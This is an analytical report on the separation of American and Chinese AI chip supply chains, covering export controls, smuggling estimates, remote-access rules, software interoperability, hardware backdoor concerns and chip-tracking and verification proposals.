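In April 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20, which the company had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The Trump administration reversed course in July and promised to grant licenses. In August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue in return.

By then Beijing was discouraging the purchases. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials pressed companies to explain why they needed it when Chinese chips were available. In September the regulator told the largest technology firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centers with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign ones. Private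 data centers could still ask for permission to buy foreign chips.

A wider trade dispute was under way at the same time. On September 29, 2025, the US issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare-earth exports. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the two countries agreed to suspend these measures after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, with the US suspending its rule for a year.

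Trump's decision to allow H200 sales took legal form in January 2026. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a total processing performance of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and 4,800, so it qualifies. Nvidia's B300 exceeds both limits. The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

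- It can send China no more than half as many units of the product as it ships to customers in the United States.
- The sales can't delay American orders or use foundry capacity that American buyers need.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter has to list any who are based in China or several other countries.

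The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Few of the chips reached their buyers. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), published on November 11, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips there had already reached China.

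Nvidia's accounts don't easily fit the Hong Kong figure. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The reported price of an H200 in late 2025 was about $27,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sales to China, or the estimate may be too high.

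Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. She didn't explain why.

If the Hong Kong figure is right, Beijing was keeping out a lot of computing power that Chinese technology firms wanted. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the stock equals 600,000 H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total chip output in 2026.

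### Who sells AI chips in China

Jensen Huang, the brokerage Bernstein and Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research have publicly estimated Nvidia's market share. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) quote Wang in *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*.

| Period | Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2021 | 95% | Huang |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein |
| May 2025 | 50% | Huang |
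| October 2025 | 0% | Huang |
| 2025 as a whole | 55% | Wang |

Huang's figure of zero and Wang's figure of 55 percent can both be roughly right. Huang was describing new sales of data-center chips after both governments had acted, while Wang's figure covers the whole year, including the months before the H20 ban. It may also include workstation cards and chips that reached China illegally.

Nvidia's share also depends on whether one counts chips, arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Suppose that 55 of every 100 chips sold are Nvidia H20s and the other 45 are Huawei Ascend 910Cs. Nvidia then supplies only 19 percent of the 16-bit arithmetic speed, because US export limits made the H20 slow, but 60 percent of the memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating answers.

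Supply figures give a rough estimate of Nvidia's share for 2026. If Chinese designers produce 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's figures imply, 40,000 licensed H200s would make up about 3.5 percent of the combined total. Even if all the chips in Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales had reached the mainland, the share would be under 8 percent. These figures leave out AMD, but they suggest that Chinese designers now supply nearly all the computing power that Chinese companies buy domestically or import legally.

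### Nvidia chips that reached China without a license

The illegal market is much larger than the licensed one. According to SemiAnalysis's data, the restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. SemiAnalysis published the figure on November 12 in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) and explained part of the basis for it three weeks later in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

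The public evidence is a mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade statistics. China records where imported goods were made, and Taiwan records where it sends its exports. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, China therefore counts it as an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China.

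Such a gap doesn't prove smuggling. Nanos and colleagues point out that import and export figures never match exactly and that the category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. The servers' average value is better evidence. Those that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines, and the average jumped in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade that year was worth at least about $11 billion.

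The trade figures support only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. $11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server holds eight chips and needs 16 kilowatts with cooling, the servers use about 0.44 gigawatts in total. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

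An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, and a newer B300 needs about 2. The estimated 1.5 gigawatts would therefore run about 1.1 million smuggled H100s, or 750,000 smuggled B300s with the computing speed of 1.7 million H100s. Either total exceeds the 890,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei is expected to make in 2026, but smugglers accumulated the Nvidia chips over several years.

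Other estimates of the number of smuggled chips are lower. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Wang puts the rented share at roughly 30 percent, which leaves just under 20 percent for smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress projected that Chinese firms would be renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2026. If that is 30 percent of the total, smuggled chips come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, at most about half of what SemiAnalysis's estimate implies. None of these sources can count the chips directly, but all of them estimate that smuggled chips far outnumber licensed H200s.

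The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion from 2023 through November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 and couldn't locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of them after further visits. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

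In November 2026 the case reached Nvidia's leadership. Huang had admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He resigned on November 11, and the board reinstated him on November 23, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026). Nvidia said it had consulted senior American officials and was confident he posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, and another committee now oversees export controls.

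Huang also changed his account of smuggling. He told senators on December 3 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of putting profit ahead of national security for years and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

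In his statement, Huang addressed what Nvidia knew but didn't dispute the volume of smuggled chips, which matters more for whether the markets have separated. Chinese laboratories that train on smuggled Nvidia chips keep writing CUDA code, and Huawei loses the sales and bug reports it would have received from them.

### Renting abroad, and the November 2026 rule

Until recently, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's best chips as long as they rented them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

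Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed a license since 2023 to buy advanced chips for use abroad. The Trump administration made it unclear whether this requirement still applied when it said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025 to license advanced chips worldwide, and had moved the older requirement into the same part of the regulations. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that Chinese-headquartered firms still needed licenses wherever they were located. The guidance let "bona fide" data center operators keep using the chips they already had (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

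That left renting as the main legal route, and an interim final rule restricted it from November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said that the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

1. Anyone who ships advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries.
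2. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, added up across the chips involved. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
3. An operator that already provided this much to Chinese firms has 90 days to obtain a license, or may "face future export restrictions".
4. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sales.

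The threshold is low for a company that trains large models. An H100 scores about 15,800, so 760 of them reach 12 million. About 220 B300s also reach it when scored at their 4-bit speed, which gives the highest score. A start-up can still rent three racks, but a leading laboratory wants tens of thousands of chips.

The 90 days end on February 17, 2027. The rule relies mainly on operators needing more chips, because an operator that never plans to buy from Nvidia again has less to lose by ignoring it. The rule also leaves gaps. For example, Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

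Companies reacted before the deadline. Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data center plans, according to Kok and colleagues. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center that would have served ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

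Chinese suppliers can't soon replace the rented computing power that the rule puts at risk. Before November, the Institute for Progress had expected the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad to rise from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027. That increase is about twice Huawei's entire output for 2026. If the rule prevents it, the slowdown will come before any extra growth at Huawei. Maybank's Benjamin Ho told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would suffer most, because they would have to rent from larger rivals.

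*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* defends the old arrangement partly with two points Just Security also makes in favor of renting, American revenue and the power to cut off access. It adds that Washington can monitor the work, and that a Chinese laboratory renting Nvidia's chips has slightly less reason to switch to Chinese ones. The last point supports Huang's view that access slows separation. But the laboratory can also use the rented chips to build a competitive model, which supporters of the rule consider the greater danger.

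The rule stopped foundries from clearing Chinese designs by transistor count. It also narrowed a fast track that approved packaging companies had used for designs from third countries. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that the aim is to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies. Korean companies fear that they will lose business, and 이 names Samsung's foundry among those at risk.

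Several Chinese designers responded that they already use domestic suppliers. Biren said it had replaced the foreign parts and services it needed, and Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame described similar arrangements, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Shares in Biren, Iluvatar and MetaX nevertheless fell to their lowest levels since the companies listed. These designers also have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's advanced production lines.

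### Which layers still work together

The sales figures show a split between suppliers, but not whether their products still work together. The table starts with the machines in the factory and ends with the models that customers use.

| Layer | Are the suppliers separate? | Does work carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | Partly. SMIC combines Dutch scanners with Chinese, American and Japanese machines | Mostly, but engineers have to readjust each step for a new machine |
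| Manufacturing process | Mostly. SMIC makes Huawei's new dies and TSMC makes Nvidia's | No. Designers have to redo the layout for each foundry |
| Memory standards | Partly. Huawei still uses South Korean HBM | Yes, as long as both sides follow the same standards |
| Links between chips | Yes. Nvidia has NVLink and Huawei has UnifiedBus | The hardware doesn't, but most programs do |
| Low-level software | Yes. CUDA and CANN | Hand-tuned code doesn't. Code in Triton or TileLang partly does |
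| Programming frameworks | No. Both sides use PyTorch | Mostly |
| Models | No. Developers publish models that run on both | Yes |

Memory could separate further. CXMT makes its ordinary DRAM to the standards of JEDEC, an industry body based in the United States, so a customer can replace Samsung's chips with CXMT's and keep most of the design. HBM has also followed JEDEC standards so far. Huawei's planned stack with 4,096 data connections would not, and a processor designed for it couldn't use a standard stack without changes. But Huawei has good reason to keep to the standards its foreign suppliers use. It still wants Korean memory for the Ascend 960DT, and TechInsights found SK Hynix chips in the Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023.

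The Chinese and Western links between chips are less separate in practice than they look. A program normally calls a communication library to do something like add up results from all the chips, and the library handles sending the data over Nvidia's NVLink or Huawei's UnifiedBus. Each company has such a library, and PyTorch can use either. A developer who switches between them can therefore keep most of the program but has to reconsider how to divide a large model, because an arrangement that suits 72 closely connected chips may be slow on a network of 8,192.

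Incompatibility matters most in low-level software, because kernels tuned for one type of chip are useless on another. Triton, from OpenAI, and TileLang, from Peking University, reduce this problem. The programmer specifies how to divide large grids of numbers into smaller tiles, and a compiler turns this into instructions for a particular chip.

The code may then run correctly but slowly. Suppose that a kernel keeps a tile of 256 by 256 results in a chip's fastest memory while it multiplies two grids. At 4 bytes each, the results take up 256 kilobytes. If another chip has only 128 kilobytes there, the programmer has to use a smaller tile, such as 256 by 128. For each step of the calculation, the chip reads one number per row and one per column:

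- The large tile needs 256 + 256 = 512 numbers for 65,536 multiplications, or one for every 128.
- The smaller tile needs 256 + 128 = 384 numbers for 32,768 multiplications, or one for every 85.

The second chip reads 50 percent more data for the same work. If memory reads already limited the program's speed, it takes about 50 percent longer to run, and an engineer has to look for a better arrangement. In tests, Triton kernels on Ascend ran far slower than Huawei's own library, which suggests that this problem is common.

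Chinese developers are starting to write code for several kinds of chips at once. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, it published kernels in both CUDA and TileLang. Huawei and Cambricon announced the same day that the model ran on their chips. Three companies worked to prepare this one famous model, and an ordinary customer can't expect the same support.

By publishing CANN's source code, Huawei lets outsiders connect tools such as Triton and TileLang to its Ascend chips, though this doesn't make CUDA programs run on them. If those tools become good enough, they will weaken the lock-in that Huawei and Nvidia both depend on, because developers will be able to move code easily between CUDA and CANN in either direction.

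There is hardly any separation at the top of the stack, in the models themselves. A model is a file of numbers and a description of how to combine them, and neither is tied to one kind of chip. DeepSeek trains on Nvidia's chips and runs its models on Huawei's. Number formats have not become a barrier either, though many observers thought they might after DeepSeek said in August 2025 it had chosen a format called UE8M0 for upcoming Chinese chips. UE8M0 is part of an open standard that Nvidia helped write, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips support it.

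### Customers outside China

A full customer split would require other countries to choose between American and Chinese chips. In May 2025, the US government began pressing them to choose. American law forbids people to deal in a product if they know that someone broke the export rules to make it. On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that this ban probably applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, because their makers had likely used American technology without a license. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules, but it soon removed those words and described a risk of violation instead.

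Beijing replied that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. A foreign company therefore risked legal trouble with Washington if it bought Ascend chips, and with Beijing if it refused them on Washington's instructions. The effect outside China was probably small at first, because Huawei was selling so few AI chips there.

Huawei has tried to find foreign buyers for its AI chips, but these efforts are still offers and plans, involving thousands of chips in a market of millions. Bloomberg reported that in 2025 Huawei offered small numbers of older Ascend chips to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed a deal at the time. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system with 3,000 Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from the project within days. In November 2025 Huawei said it planned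 to sell its newer AI chips in South Korea.

The United States has meanwhile promoted its own exports. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which supports packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies in the Gulf, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. If both bought the maximum, the 70,000 chips would have the computing power of about 160,000 H100s, nearly a fifth of that of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

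The November 2026 rule works against this program in some countries. A Malaysian or Brazilian company now needs a license for chips that an American cloud provider can install in the same country without one. Washington makes this distinction because it suspects that many chips sold in Southeast Asia ended up serving China. But a government that wants its own data centers may see the rule as pressure to rent from American companies, and Huawei could promote its chips as available without Washington's permission.

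Huawei would need chips to take advantage of this, but according to Kok and colleagues, even domestic customers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for its latest ones. While the shortage lasts, every Ascend chip Huawei exports is one fewer for Chinese laboratories. Beijing has shown with the H200 that it's prepared to leave those laboratories short of chips to help domestic industry, but it hasn't yet shown whether it would do so to win customers abroad.

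## What a split would change for security

The US and Chinese governments both give security as a reason to rely on domestic suppliers. A full split would leave each country with chips that the other can't switch off. It would also affect how far a software flaw can spread, whether either government can check what the other is building, and how much China would lose in a war over Taiwan.

### Trusting a chip that someone else made

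A hardware backdoor is a hidden circuit that lets an outsider get into a computer or change how it works. A remote shut-off, or kill switch, stops or slows a chip when someone sends a command or withholds a permission. Neither needs much silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one proposed off-switch built from small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand of them would add at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

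Ordinary testing won't reliably find a hidden malicious circuit, because its designer can make it wait for a particular input. If it reacts only to one 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second could need up to 585 years to find it. Testers can instead cut the chip open and compare it with the design. A German team that tried this on four chips, made on 90- to 28-nanometer processes, reported in 2023 that it found 37 of the 40 differences it had planted. But the team had the original design files, which customers don't get, and AI accelerators are far larger than those chips and have much smaller features.

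A supplier can also control a chip through its firmware (the chip's built-in software), which is easier than hiding a circuit in it. According to Ansari, the H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and checks the signature against keys fused into the chip at the factory. This prevents tampering by others, but Nvidia can still change the chip's behavior through an update. Huawei's customers depend on Huawei's updates in much the same way. A buyer can block remote commands by refusing updates and disconnecting the data center from the internet, but a chip designed to shut down when a permission expires would still do so.

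When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it said the company's H20 chip could be tracked and turned off remotely. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts and a call by US lawmakers for tracking features. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had commercial reasons at the time to discourage H20 purchases. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law.

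Nvidia denied the accusation. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that backdoors and kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It gives the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. This is a good argument against adding kill switches, but it doesn't help a Chinese buyer confirm that Nvidia's chips have none.

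China has some grounds for suspicion. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the National Security Agency intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance devices. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. In both cases, officials tampered with products after they left the factory, and neither is evidence of a backdoor in an Nvidia chip.

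The public case against Huawei's network equipment has a similar gap in evidence. Australia kept the company out of its 5G networks in 2018. The United States banned Huawei's routers in 2019 over fears of backdoors, according to Asia Times. American officials said in 2020 that Huawei could secretly get into mobile networks through access points meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials never published their evidence.

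Britain examined Huawei's products more closely than any other Western country, through a special center that opened in 2010. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's engineering, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre didn't think the Chinese state had caused them. In 2020 Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main new reason was the American chip sanctions, which would force Huawei to redesign its products around other parts. Separating the supply chains made Huawei's products harder to trust, because British experts didn't think they could vouch for the redesigned versions.

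Nobody has publicly proved that Nvidia's or Huawei's products contain a deliberate backdoor. A government can still reasonably avoid foreign chips, because a shut-off could disable much of a country's AI capacity at once and nobody can rule that danger out. Switching to domestic chips takes the power to shut them off away from a foreign supplier. Countries that make no AI chips gain less from a split. A Brazilian buyer could choose whether to depend on Nvidia or Huawei, but would be no better able to check either company's chips.

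### Two platforms and two sets of flaws

Most security holes are mistakes, and a mistake in a dominant product exposes nearly everyone. In 2003 the security expert Daniel Geer and six colleagues made this argument about Microsoft, whose Windows ran on almost all personal computers. By the same reasoning, a single flaw is less likely to affect all of the world's AI systems if some run on Nvidia's chips and others on Huawei's.

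The numbers here are invented to illustrate what hardware diversity does and doesn't improve. Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a way to disable every chip on a well-examined platform, and a 30 percent chance on a poorly examined one.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all chips | Chance of losing some or all | Average share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-examined platform | 10% | 10% | 10% |
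| Two well-examined platforms, half the chips each | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| One well-examined and one poorly examined, half each | 3% | 37% | 20% |

A second platform makes total failure much rarer but partial failure more common, and a weak second platform also raises the average loss. A company that keeps the same AI model on both platforms gives thieves two ways to reach it, so the third column better measures that company's risk of theft. DeepSeek is in this position because it trains on Nvidia's chips and runs its models on Huawei's.

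The table also assumes that the two platforms' flaws are unrelated. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Nvidia's and Huawei's systems also share a lot of software, such as PyTorch, so a flaw in that software could affect both.

Research on graphics chips provides examples both for and against hardware diversity as a defense. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto changed stored bits in an Nvidia card by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows of its memory, and a single changed bit cut one model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. The weakness comes from the physics of DRAM, which Huawei's chips also use. But a flaw called LeftoverLocals, disclosed in 2024, let one program read data that another had left on chips from AMD,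 Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. It didn't affect Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's products have had years of outside scrutiny, which is partly why their list of known flaws is long. *Lightning* (2021) sorted the known weaknesses of graphics chips into information leaks through timing or power use, faults that attackers cause on purpose, and ordinary software bugs. In 2024 and 2025 the security firm Wiz found flaws in an Nvidia tool that could let one cloud customer take over a machine shared with others, and Nvidia fixed them.

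Too little research has been published on the security of Huawei's Ascend chips and their CANN software to say whether they are more or less secure than Nvidia's platform. *Ascend-CC* (2024) proposes a way to protect models and data on an Ascend chip even if the owner of the host computer is hostile, but it doesn't show how well the chips customers can buy resist attack. The silent corruption of answers that Yu found in CANN was a reliability fault, but security flaws also survive in untested code.

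Outsiders can't easily learn more because few foreign researchers can get an Ascend chip, and American guidance makes using one legally risky. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have also required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and have restricted what researchers can publish or send abroad. The government may learn of a flaw in CANN before Huawei's customers do. CANN's source code is now public, which should help because anyone can look for flaws, although attackers can read it too.

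### Location checks and off-switches in American chips

The feature that China accuses Nvidia of hiding is one that many American lawmakers want to require openly. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling harder by checking where exported AI chips are. The best-developed method uses the speed of light:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
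2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the time, *t*, that this took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than *c* × *t* / 2, where *c* is the speed of light.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 900 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow response may only mean that the network is busy, so the method can confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't show where a missing one has gone. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

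A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could use a computer in Singapore to answer location checks meant for the chip in Shenzhen. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted a similar key from an Intel server processor with equipment that cost under $1,000. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would be much harder.

The chip industry has been more doubtful about tracking in public than in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already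 in Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes work on the H100. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist quoted by Asia Times, thinks real-time tracking isn't feasible on a large scale, though his objection applies less to occasional checks.

The bill has become weaker since 2025. The original would have made the Commerce Department require location checks within 180 days, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in March 2026 allows a year and doesn't require the checks to be electronic. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic audits would satisfy this version, and that owners could move chips before an expected audit. The bill also doesn't require kill switches, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*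 says the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

On December 8, 2026, the House received the text of an annual defense bill that includes chip-tracking requirements (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill also includes a softened MATCH Act, which had seemed likely to wait until 2027, and an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Support grew after Jensen Huang testified the week before (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. In July, Beijing had denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

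Researchers have proposed chips that would enforce rules as well as report their location. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out the general case in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarizes two designs from RAND:

- **Offline licensing:** The chip needs a digital license to keep running. Under RAND's scheme, it drops to 1 percent of its normal speed when the license expires.
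- **Fixed set:** The chip can exchange data quickly only with a group of approved chips, so a buyer can't combine many small purchases into a large cluster.

Neither is ready for use against a determined government. Ansari reports a CNAS estimate that such functions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Fixed sets may also lose their value as developers learn to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across computers on different continents.

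None of these functions would cover a chip like the Ascend 950, which Huawei designs and SMIC makes under Chinese law. If Beijing wanted similar functions, it would keep the keys itself. The Chip Security Act doesn't cover American data centers either, since it applies only to chips that leave the United States. The act could help stop smuggling, but it wouldn't let either country see what the other's companies are doing.

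Location checks could also push some buyers toward Huawei. An American law that adds tracking won't reassure a government that already worries about a remote shut-off. The bill's sponsors expected the opposite. The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025) says reliable checks could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partners. A Malaysian company that could prove where its chips were might then find it easier to buy from Nvidia. This would work only if Washington relaxed other rules in return, but the December bill combines the tracking requirements with new restrictions.

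### Counting chips and checking an agreement

Some researchers want the United States and China to agree on limits for the most powerful AI models. No such agreement exists, and each side would want proof that the other was keeping to it. Most proposals for checking compliance start by counting chips, which is easier when few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) bases its plan for tracking new chips on the dominance of TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Every Chinese substitute for those companies adds a factory whose output foreigners can't easily check.

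Even today, the count of who owns the world's leading AI chips is incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

Small errors in estimates of Chinese factories' output can amount to a lot of computing power. If outsiders missed 1,000 wafers a month at SMIC, those wafers would yield 206,000 to 461,000 chips a year, equal to about 105,000 to 235,000 H100s, assuming 43 to 96 working Ascend 950 dies per wafer, two dies per chip and a 20 percent loss in packaging. Published estimates of China's advanced output differ by about 25,000 wafers a month. Such errors matter little when comparing national totals, because Nvidia's output is so much larger, but they matter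 a great deal for an agreement that bans individual training runs.

How much computing power a country can safely leave uncounted depends on the limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a limit, shown in this table. The times assume 10,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| Operations allowed in one training run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the limit |
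|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 4 days |
| 10²⁵ | 39 days |
| 10²⁷ | 11 years |

A hidden group of 10,000 H100s could easily break the strictest limit but would take far too long to reach the loosest. It is also about the smallest group that satellites can reliably find. It would draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the cooling equipment for that much heat is unusual on a building of that size. A facility with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Even groups of 10,000 to 100,000 may escape notice if the owner is trying to hide them.

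Chinese chips would be somewhat easier to find, because they use more electricity for the same computing power. If the rest of the data center is equally efficient, a 10-megawatt site full of Huawei's Atlas 350 cards has the 8-bit computing power of fewer than 5,000 H100s. This difference will shrink as Huawei's chips improve.

Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing, and they can do much of this without trusting the other country's chips. The simplest method is to send people, as countries have done for arms control. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, checked what came out, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests cameras that would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered chips, along with a register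 of factories in the supply chain.

Cameras can't show what a chip is calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices called network taps, which record a random sample of the data passing between servers. One way to use them would be:

1. The host country declares which chips it has and what work they are doing.
2. The taps record samples of the data going in and out.
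3. The host explains each sample, giving the program and the data that produced it.
4. A separate group of computers that both sides trust repeats that work and compares the results.
5. If they don't match, inspectors investigate.

Sampling can be very effective. If a fraction *f* of the work is forbidden and inspectors check *n* random samples, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For example, if 1 percent of the work is forbidden, inspectors who check 300 samples have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation. The calculation assumes that the taps cover every connection and that a mismatch always exposes forbidden work.

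Two hardware ecosystems make the fourth step harder. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips may add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the same program can give slightly different answers on each. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a cheat might be able to hide something within them. Inspectors could also repeat work done on Huawei's chips using other Huawei chips, but would then need to ensure that nobody had prepared those chips in advance.

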